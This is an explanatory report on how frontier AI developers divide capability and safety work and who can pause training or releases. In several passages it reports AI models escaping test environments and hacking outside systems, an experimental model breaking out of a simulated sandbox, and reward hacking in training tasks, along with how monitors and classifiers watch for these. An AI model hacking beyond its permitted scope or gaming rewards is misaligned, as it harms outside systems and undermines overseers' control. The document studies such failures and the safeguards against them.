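# How frontier AI developers separate capability and safety work, and who decides to stop

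## What do capability and safety teams do, and what can be stopped?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has capability teams, which mainly work to make models more able, faster or cheaper, and safety teams, which mainly work to find, measure or reduce the harm models can do. Both often work on the same model at once. When the teams find reason to think a model is dangerous, someone in the company has to make a stop decision, which means deciding whether to halt, delay or restrict work on the model, or withdraw it.

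That choice became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and of four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported. That same month, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models got into real computer systems without permission, and it discussed them further in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies then paused part of their work. What they paused and what continued is hard to understand without knowing roughly how a developer builds a model.

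### One model, from plan to release

Suppose a developer starts building a new model, M. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for governments written by more than 100 independent experts, describes development as a series of stages that often overlap and repeat.

Before training starts, capability staff plan how large M should be, how many chips it needs and what data it should learn from. Safety staff begin with threat modelling. They work out, step by step, how someone could use M to cause a disaster, or how M could cause one unprompted, and they choose tests that would give early warning. They may also ask the data team to remove material on dangerous pathogens from the training data. The experts estimate that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so it is cheapest to decide against M at this stage, before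 the company spends that money.

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, M learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Capability staff keep the job running, repair faults and check whether M is improving as they predicted. Safety staff tend to have less to do at this stage, though they can test checkpoints, saved copies of the unfinished model. Security engineers guard the weights, the numbers that store what M has learned, because anyone who copies them has the model.

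The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which M attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and software rewards it for good results. Each task comes in an environment, which consists of the files and tools M may use and a grader that scores the outcome. Capability staff build these environments in large numbers. Safety staff look for reward hacking, in which M gets the reward without doing the task.

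The work of capability and safety teams overlaps in maintaining reinforcement learning (RL) environments. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them, so it froze changes for about a month. The monitoring and quality teams rebuilt the checking system while the owners of each environment tested and repaired their own work. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults ranging from reward hacking to tasks that did not work. It also found cases where a human reviewer had dismissed a correct flag from an automated monitor. A broken task wastes training and may teach the model to cheat, so repairing it helps both groups. RL also matters more to capability than it used to, because recent gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer when they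 answer, rather than from model size.

Developers alternate between this later training and tests. Capability staff test whether M does useful work better than the last model. Safety staff measure how much damage M could do in the worst case, so they often test a version that does not refuse dangerous requests and give it the best tools available. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published rules on dangerous capabilities, treats even such a result as a lower bound because outsiders may later find ways to get more out of the model. Red teams, groups that attack a model as an adversary would, search for failures that fixed tests miss. A clean result is limited evidence of safety, because red teams with little time or access overlook faults and models have become better at telling a test from real use. The tests can also do harm, as Hugging Face learned.

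Employees may start to use M long before any customer does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that develops it. At this stage M writes code, analyses experiments and perhaps launches training runs. Capability staff can use it to build M's successor. Safety staff help decide who may use M and with what permissions, and they monitor what it does. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses, with wide variation between jobs.

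For a public release, product and capability staff build an app for M or an interface that lets other programmers use it. Safety staff build filters and try to break them, debate whether to give M to a small group of customers first, and help write the system card, which reports how the company tested the model. After the release, they watch for misuse. The developer can still cut off access at this stage if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

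### The kinds of safety work

The people who do this work have different skills and look at different evidence. Alignment researchers try to make a model behave as intended and remain responsive to human oversight. For example, to learn what reward hacking does to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible or had already happened. It then put the model into simulated cyber incidents, with a second model making up the results of every action. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other simulated systems. Several of Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. Anthropic ran the experiment itself and tested the models only in simulation, but the results give a reason to treat faulty training tasks as a safety problem.

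Staff who test for dangerous capabilities find out what a model could do if it, or someone using it, tried to cause harm. Their work improves safety indirectly, by giving others evidence to act on. Staff who build safeguards against misuse try to stop malicious users. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, close accounts and check who the customers are. Even a well-aligned model needs these safeguards, because a model that faithfully follows instructions will also follow a criminal's.

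Security engineers used to worry mainly about theft. Anthropic now also lists the danger that its own models will hack their way out of its systems, and it has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Many of the people who do this kind of work are not on a safety team. Earlier in 2026, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and researchers rotated out of pretraining and RL to work on safeguards and security. A count of safety staff in one month may therefore be a poor guide to the number in the next. Policy and governance staff write the company's rules, prepare its public reports and deal with governments and outside testers.

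### Where safety staff sit, and what they can decide

A company can place its safety staff in a separate team, with its own managers and research agenda, which brings findings and requests to the people who train models. It can also put them inside capability teams, where they hear of problems early but answer to a manager who is also responsible for finishing a model. Or it can set up a review body outside the safety and capability teams that reads the evidence and gives advice or a verdict before the company takes its next step.

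Real companies mix these. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a new vice president for both research and safety, according to a Wired report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety work integrated with model development and involved earlier in launch decisions. Yet the safety systems group kept its own interim head, and OpenAI still had a separate Head of Preparedness. It also has a review body, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company.

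An organisation chart of this sort doesn't show who can stop M. A reporting line determines who sets a person's goals and judges their work. A person has the power to decide if the company needs their approval to go on, or if their objection is enough to halt it. That power doesn't always follow seniority. The SAG makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. Staff much further down have real authority to stop something very small, a running job. When OpenAI's monitors raise a highest-priority alert about a job, they page the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the job if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

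### How large is a stop?

Stops differ enormously in size, and news reports tend to use the same word, "pause", for all of them.

| Level | What halts | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One workload | A single job on the company's computers | Everything else |
| A class of tests or training environments | All jobs of one risky kind, such as tests of hacking ability | Other tests and training |
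| A training run | Training of one model, or a run the company has planned | Other runs, research and products |
| Internal deployment | Employees' use of the model | Further training and testing; use of older models |
| A public release | Customers' access | Training, testing and internal use |
| A whole programme | All work on the company's most capable models | Older products and unrelated research |

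The levels do not always nest, and a company can combine them. In August 2026, OpenAI had individual workloads on hold, had just ended a two-week pause in RL for its latest models intended for deployment, and was holding back its largest planned RL run. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products continued, according to Fortune. The headline that OpenAI "paused training" covers all of this. A stop can also undo completed training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of one model's RL and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

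Of these levels, a delayed release is the easiest to mistake for a halt. Suppose the developer finishes M but withholds it from customers for three months. Capability staff can still train M, use it to write code and start on its successor. The company gives up revenue, and the public gains protection against customers who would misuse M. The delay doesn't prevent theft of the weights or an accident during a test, and it may not slow the company's progress. A stop earlier in development has a wider effect because it can also delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) made this point about Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model.

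Internal deployment has made the difference larger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and possibly only internally. It proposed a dedicated board and a dedicated team to supervise such use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) described developers as increasingly using highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

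Kwon and Casper explain why a check at release comes too late to cover internal use. A company often runs its internal models with fewer safeguards, reasoning that it knows its employees and controls the setting. It may also give those models access that no customer would get, such as permission to change experimental code. Staff can adjust an internal model continuously, so there may be no obvious moment to review it. What a model does inside the company this year also helps determine what the company can sell next year, and how soon.

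A broad halt to internal work also sets back safety research, because alignment researchers need access to the strongest models for their experiments. OpenAI acknowledged this in August when it chose to move safety and alignment workloads into its more secure environments first.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Most large developers have written down in advance what should trigger stronger protections or a stop. A company's published set of these rules is called a frontier safety framework. The basic rule is that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous capability, known as a capability threshold, the company must have certain protections in place before it takes a certain step. Under OpenAI's rules, for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat.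 A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it is released, and a model at the more severe "Critical" level needs them even during development.

Work can therefore continue after a model crosses a threshold, if the protections are ready. It is also not always clear whether a model has crossed one. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It then paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its tightened security requirements and let the others continue.

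Frameworks also differ in whether they provide for halting deployment, development, or both. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Amazon committed not to deploy a model whose risks it could not contain, but METR found no matching condition for development. The framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, requires it to restrict deployment if it lacks the necessary safeguards against misuse, and to pause further work on the model's capabilities if it lacks the necessary security. These counts date from December 2025 and include an Anthropic policy that the company has since replaced. Axios reported that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if a model's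 capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them.

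## How has OpenAI arranged its safety work?

Since 2023 OpenAI has had five main teams working on safety, several of them at the same time. It has closed three, and since August 2026 it and the press have disagreed about whether a fourth still exists. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a single AI system about as capable as a person.

| Team | Main task | Heads | What became of it |
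|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Closed, May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on how ready the world is for AGI | Miles Brundage | Closed, October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam | Closed, early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assess and reduce catastrophic risks from models | Aleksander Madry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Disputed since August 2026 |
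| Safety Systems | Align and test OpenAI's models | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain | Active, under a research executive since July 2026 |

### Superalignment and the promised computing power

OpenAI already had people working on the safety of products like ChatGPT when it announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. The new team would work on future systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that developers train models to behave well partly by having people judge what the models do, and that people will not be able to reliably judge systems much smarter than they are. OpenAI aimed to solve this problem within four years. The team hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned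 models and seeing whether it could detect them.

The team started with powerful backing. Sutskever, who led it with Leike, was an OpenAI founder and the company's chief scientist. OpenAI also publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, which for a developer mostly means access to specialised chips.

The terms of that promise were loose. OpenAI committed the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team had no clear claim to all of it. The 20% also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply later quadrupled, the same amount would be 5% of the total. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) also quotes a source who said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in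 each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. A daily.dev summary of a later New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, puts the figure at 1–2%, but doesn't make clear what that is a percentage of. On the most generous reading of the promise, even 1–2% would have been on schedule, but the team closed after ten months, long before the fourth year.

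Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests for computing power. Leaders reviewed the computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra in between. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever backed the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and then stopped coming to work. Without him, the team had nobody with enough standing to argue for its share. But one source said the shortage dated from the team's first days.

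These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, so there is good evidence of a shortage, though not of its exact size.

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. Besides complaining about chips, he wrote in posts quoted in Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He thought safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and wanted the company to put more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generation of models. Palazzolo reported in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike also felt Superalignment had too little say over the rest of the company's work.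 Later that month, Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same research.

OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would find them other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and described a different approach, with much more weight on testing models in development than on working out in theory how to make future ones safe. They wanted "harmony of safety and capabilities". OpenAI gave a similar reason for its reorganisation two years later.

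### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

According to Quartz, the AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for more capable AI. Brundage, its head, wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that his job was to advise the company's executives and board. His advice could reach the people who decide on a launch, but it wasn't binding. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and he cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. OpenAI closed the team and moved its economic researchers to Ronnie Chatterji, the chief economist, and the others to various teams.

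A month earlier, Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team under Achiam, a safety researcher. OpenAI closed it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist" and left the company that July.

Descriptions of the mission alignment team's work differ somewhat. Platformer wrote that OpenAI had created it to promote the company's mission. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted a more technical description from OpenAI, about making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Gizmodo described it as the apparent successor to Superalignment. Despite the similar names, a team of seven that promoted the company's mission was a poor replacement for a research group of 25 with a claim, though a vague one, on a large share of the company's chips.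 Its closure is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's technical safety research.

### Preparedness and Safety Systems

The other two teams deal with models that OpenAI is building or already sells. OpenAI set up Preparedness in 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Its first head was Madry, a professor at MIT. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to capability work on AI reasoning, and Candela took over. Candela left the role in less than a year, announcing in the spring of 2025 that he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI.

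In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson explained this change to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry. The spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and spread preparedness work, such as evaluations and safeguards, across several teams. This was more than a year before anyone reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team.

OpenAI later decided to have a head of Preparedness again. It advertised the job at a salary of $550,000 plus shares, and in February 2026 it hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, as Mint reported in *'Things to move fast'*. Altman said that extremely powerful models were coming soon and that he would work closely with Scandinaro on changes across the company. Working closely with the chief executive could have given Scandinaro a lot of influence, but we can't infer from this how many people he managed.

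Safety Systems had a steadier history. Weng led it until she left in 2024. Her successor was Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), his work covered model alignment, training that rewards models for following written rules, and preparedness evaluations. So Heidecke was responsible for some of the work that the name "Preparedness" suggests, and his departure affected both teams.

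### The July 2026 reorganisation

Heidecke told colleagues in the second week of July 2026 that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by Maxwell Zeff of Wired that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, would be interim head of safety systems under her. OpenAI was still looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke, according to Stan.

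Chen wanted to bring safety staff in earlier because OpenAI was training models much faster than before and had shortened its release cycles. As a result, he wrote, it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Suppose a company releases a new model once a year and its safety team needs six weeks to test each one. The team can wait until the model is finished. If the company releases a model every two months, those six weeks take up most of the cycle, so testing has to start while the model is still changing, and the testers need to know what the training staff plan to change next.

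Faster releases make coordination more valuable, but they also leave less time to find faults and argue about them. Putting safety staff under a research executive helps only with coordination. OpenAI could also have reduced the pressure by releasing models less often, but Chen takes the faster pace as given in published remarks. In the week of the memo, OpenAI had just launched GPT-5.6, its most capable model yet for autonomous coding, and had reported that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

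The reorganisation may have changed less at the top than it appears. Glaese had been head of alignment before she took the new job, so the executive put in charge of OpenAI's safety teams already had a background in safety. Chen's job also already combined capability and safety. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Altman announced that Chen would advance both. Stan counted the July change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Zeff's report doesn't name the manager Heidecke had reported to, so it is hard to say how much the reporting line changed for Safety Systems.

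The move also did not go smoothly. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited another Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation just as the company discovered that those models had escaped their test environment and hacked outside systems. No public evidence shows that the reorganisation helped cause the escape.

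### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI called this "streamlining" as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Scandinaro remained at OpenAI and would study the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, the Italian news agency Adnkronos reported in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, citing the Financial Times.

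An OpenAI spokesperson denied the main claim, telling The Next Web, a technology news site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. OpenAI gave the same statement to ETV Bharat, which reported it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Next Web added the denial to the top of its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

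The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. Both describe separate senior people in charge of separate kinds of risk, and neither describes OpenAI giving up the work. They differ on whether this arrangement is still a team. OpenAI has a team, led by Jain, if that means a group of people who work on the same problem and share a boss. The Financial Times may well be right if a team needs a head whose only job is preparedness and staff who work for that head. The arrangement OpenAI itself described in April 2025, with the work spread across several teams, would not have met that second definition either.

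OpenAI has not said publicly how many people work on preparedness, whether they have their own budget, or whether Scandinaro still has the title he was hired with. He may be the unnamed self-improvement lead in OpenAI's statement, since the subject matches. Jain was the interim head of safety systems in July, and in August OpenAI called her "our head of safety", which could reflect a promotion or just be a shorter version of the same title.

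The most serious criticism in Constantin's article is that no single team has the whole picture, because biology, cyber and self-improvement are in different hands. That would matter if, say, a model's hacking ability made its ability to improve itself more dangerous and each lead had tested only one of the two. But Jain and the SAG are both in a position to put the findings together. Outsiders can't yet tell whether either does this well, which is a better question than whether the team still exists.

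### Headcount, reporting lines and the power to delay

A reorganisation can change how many people do safety work, whom they report to, or who can delay a launch, and a change in one need not affect the others. News reports on these reorganisations at OpenAI tend to treat them all as a loss of safety capacity.

When OpenAI closed Superalignment and Mission Alignment, it reassigned the staff who remained. Reports in August 2026 conflicted, with Engadget writing of "staff cuts" and Constantin finding that nobody seemed to have lost a job. The best-documented fall in safety headcount came from people leaving. By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). That figure is now two years old and doesn't show how many people do the work today.

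The more recent evidence is mostly about individual departures. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, OpenAI lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, in July 2026 and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, by mid-August. In October it defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Losing experienced leaders can do disproportionate damage, but one source told Axios that the wider wave of executive exits was an overdue removal of weak managers. Even a full staff list would not show who had moved from safety to other work within the company. Madry and Candela stayed at OpenAI when they left Preparedness, but one went to work on reasoning and the other on healthcare.

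The July reorganisation changed a reporting line. If that structure still holds, the person in charge of biological risk reports to Jain, who reports to Glaese, whose job also includes research. This affects whose goals count when a safety researcher and a training team compete for chips or time. But a team's influence depends only partly on its reporting line. The chief scientist co-led Superalignment, at least formally, for its whole existence, yet the team's position collapsed when he stopped coming to work.

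Neither OpenAI's statements nor the press reports about July and August 2026 show any change in who can delay a launch. Chen promised safety staff an earlier role in launch decisions, which may help them a great deal, but he did not say they could stop a launch. The early 2025 change probably had more effect on who can delay one, because it put safety governance under the SAG. Agarwal then chaired the group, and OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that she was making all the decisions about which safeguards were needed in light of test results. The chair rotates every year, so she may have passed the role on before she left.

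Before that, much seems to have depended on individual executives. Fortune reported that in 2024 Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side, and that staff got only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch. OpenAI had both a Preparedness team and a Safety Systems team at the time. When Murati left that autumn, the company lost one of the people who had been settling these disputes, although no safety team had moved within the organization. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one stage been, in their view, the only person in a safety role with any real power.

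## How do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers arrange theirs?

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies on their safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also asked companies to name their technical safety teams, describe each team's work and estimate its size. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai named their teams. Of these four, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+".

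Reporting lines are harder to establish than team names. In the table, "unclear" marks points that neither the companies' survey answers nor the outside reviews settle.

| Developer | Safety teams | Whom they report to | When they enter | Separate review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems, with leads for biology, cyber and AI self-improvement | Mia Glaese, vice president for research and safety | Before release, and earlier under the July 2026 plan | SAG, which advises leadership |
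| Anthropic | Alignment, Interpretability, Frontier Red Team, Safeguards, Security | Red team: co-founder Jack Clark. Some alignment staff: Jan Leike. Others: unclear | From the design of RL tasks until after release | An internal stress-testing team; METR for some incidents |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment, among others | Unclear | Before release; its framework also covers internal use | Internal councils, with unclear power to halt a launch |
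| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | No evidence of a meaningful team, according to the index | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | Unclear | Mainly product safety | Unclear |

### Anthropic's safety teams

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed five teams. Alignment looks for risks in the company's models and for ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. Interpretability studies how models work internally. The Frontier Red Team examines what the newest models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Societal Impacts and Economic Research study how people use AI and how it affects work. Anthropic also has a Safeguards organisation, which builds protections for the models customers use and maintains the rules for users.

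Leike, who used to co-lead Superalignment at OpenAI, manages at least some of Anthropic's alignment staff. Andrea Vallone, who founded a safety research team at OpenAI, joined them in January 2026 and reports to him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. It is unclear whom Leike reports to, so we can't tell how far up the company a dispute between alignment and training staff has to go before one person can settle it.

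Alignment work at Anthropic starts during training, when alignment staff help the RL teams improve the tasks a model learns from, and continues with audits before release. These audits can miss serious faults. After examining four incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether the target was real and had no solution within the permitted scope, but has since added one. In this kind of exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

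Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for ways the company's own alignment methods and safety arguments could fail. In 2025 the team reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, and METR reviewed the same report from outside. In an internal review like this, a second group of experts checks a safety argument before executives rely on it, though those experts still work for Anthropic.

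Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Anthropic also plans to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as its own risk assessment staff.

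### The Frontier Red Team and Safeguards

In March 2026 Anthropic moved the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, led by Clark, who became Head of Public Benefit. It started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic said the institute's goal was to tell the world what the company learns about the challenges of powerful AI and to work with outsiders on the risks.

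The red team's work is more technical than that goal suggests. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes a project in which the team used Claude to search the Firefox browser's code for security holes, then tested whether Claude could work out how to exploit them without help. Such results matter to the public because attackers might soon have similar tools, and to Anthropic because it has to decide what protections a model needs.

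Clark, who manages the red team, doesn't have to get the next model finished, so he has less reason to play down an alarming result. But the team may hear about training decisions later than it would if it sat with the people who make them. OpenAI made roughly the opposite choice in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under a research executive to involve them earlier. Neither company has published evidence showing which arrangement catches more problems.

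Anthropic introduced a research team within Safeguards, the Safeguards Research Team, in 2025 and named ten members, including its head, Mrinank Sharma. They worked on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), automated red teaming, and ways to monitor models for misuse and misalignment. The team was to work closely with the larger Safeguards organisation, which could build the team's findings into products.

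Sharma left in February 2026. In a farewell letter quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen the same struggle in himself and in society. The Decoder took the letter as a sign that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. It may have, but the passage cites no decision that Sharma opposed, so it is weak evidence about how much influence his team had. Ethan Perez, another safety leader at Anthropic, called Sharma's work critical to improving safety at Anthropic and other labs, according to Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry*.

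Anthropic sets itself goals for safety work in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It shares the full version with every full-time employee, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an Anthropic body with powers over board seats, and publishes a redacted version. This gives staff, including engineers on capability teams, an unusually direct way to check whether the company has met its goals. One goal was an internal report on how different rules for keeping customer data could improve Safeguards. Anthropic finished the report by April 2026 and sent it to its leaders, leaving them to decide what to do with it.

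The clearest example of influence is Anthropic's security team, which for a few months, at least, had a strong say in what other staff worked on. In early April it directed a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Each group that joined had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job.

### Who builds Anthropic's training tasks, and who checks them

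At Anthropic, the staff who build an RL environment are called its owners, and separate environment quality and monitoring teams check their work. If an owner builds a task that asks a model to repair a faulty program, but the grader checks only whether an error message has disappeared, the model could get the reward by deleting the message and leaving the fault in place.

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had an automated system that reviewed all environments before and during training runs. When the system flagged one, a human had to decide whether the fault was real, and these decisions became the bottleneck.

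During its April freeze on changes to environments, Anthropic changed the rules for both groups. All tasks and rewards must now follow an agreed specification, and an environment repaired by an owner needs a new certificate before another training run can use it. The specification also covers a fault that no owner would notice in a single task. Some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which the monitors need to read.

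Certification gives the checkers some real power, but only over one environment at a time. Much also depends on the people who rule on flags, some of whom dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these reviewers worked with the owners or for the monitoring team. A reviewer close to the owner may want to keep the environment running, while an outside reviewer may not understand it well enough to tell a fault from a false alarm. To address both problems, Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with owners to make the monitors more accurate.

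After the July incidents, Anthropic also built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, to catch models trying to break out of high-risk environments during training. At the end of August, some of these environments were still on hold because nobody had yet reviewed them by hand.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's main group working on the most severe risks is its AGI Safety and Alignment team. In 2024 the team said it had one branch for alignment research and another, called Frontier Safety, that tested for dangerous capabilities and worked on the company's frontier safety framework.

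The company has also described two internal councils. In April 2025 it wrote that an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studied AGI's risks and recommended safety measures. This council worked with a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed research and projects against the company's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who was in charge of responsibility, co-chaired the second council.

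Both councils could look at a project from outside the team building it, but their leaders were senior figures in the company. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute index still found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of Google DeepMind's executives. It recommended that the company settle who has this authority, appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit.

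Google DeepMind has updated its safety framework to include manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. It told the institute that, by its own assessment, it had put every policy and safeguard the latest version requires into practice. Before it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, it gave outside testers a version without the safety filters relevant to their field. It published summaries of the testers' findings and kept the final say over what the summaries included.

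The survey also showed that what a company publishes about a model can depend on whether it counts the model as new. Google DeepMind made what it called "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the last safety tests and the release, and did not mention them in the model's public summary. It explained that its fuller framework reports contain more detail, and that it considered the earlier 3.0 Pro its last "new" flagship under the framework. The changes may well have been harmless, but if a company can treat a stronger model as an update, its safety staff may have less chance to publish their findings about it, even if they did the same tests.

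### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Meta named two groups in its survey answer. One covers preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and is part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops its Muse models. The other works on AI security. The first group is organizationally close to capability staff, but we can't tell from this whose approval a release needs. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index, partly because its safety framework now had more detail on how the company identifies risks. The experts still wanted Meta to set up a way to audit whether it follows the framework.

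xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell from fourth place to seventh. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. They also found no procedure linking a crossed capability threshold to a decision about deployment, so a bad test result would not necessarily change anything. The company did not answer the survey, and the index counts answering it as a point in a company's favour. xAI's low grade therefore partly reflects its silence, and it could have safety staff whose work the experts had no way to see. The missing procedure is a more serious criticism, since a framework is supposed to spell out what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

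xAI has also lost many senior people. Two more co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced their departures in February 2026, by which time half of the original 12 founders had gone. These departures don't tell us how many safety staff the company had or lost.

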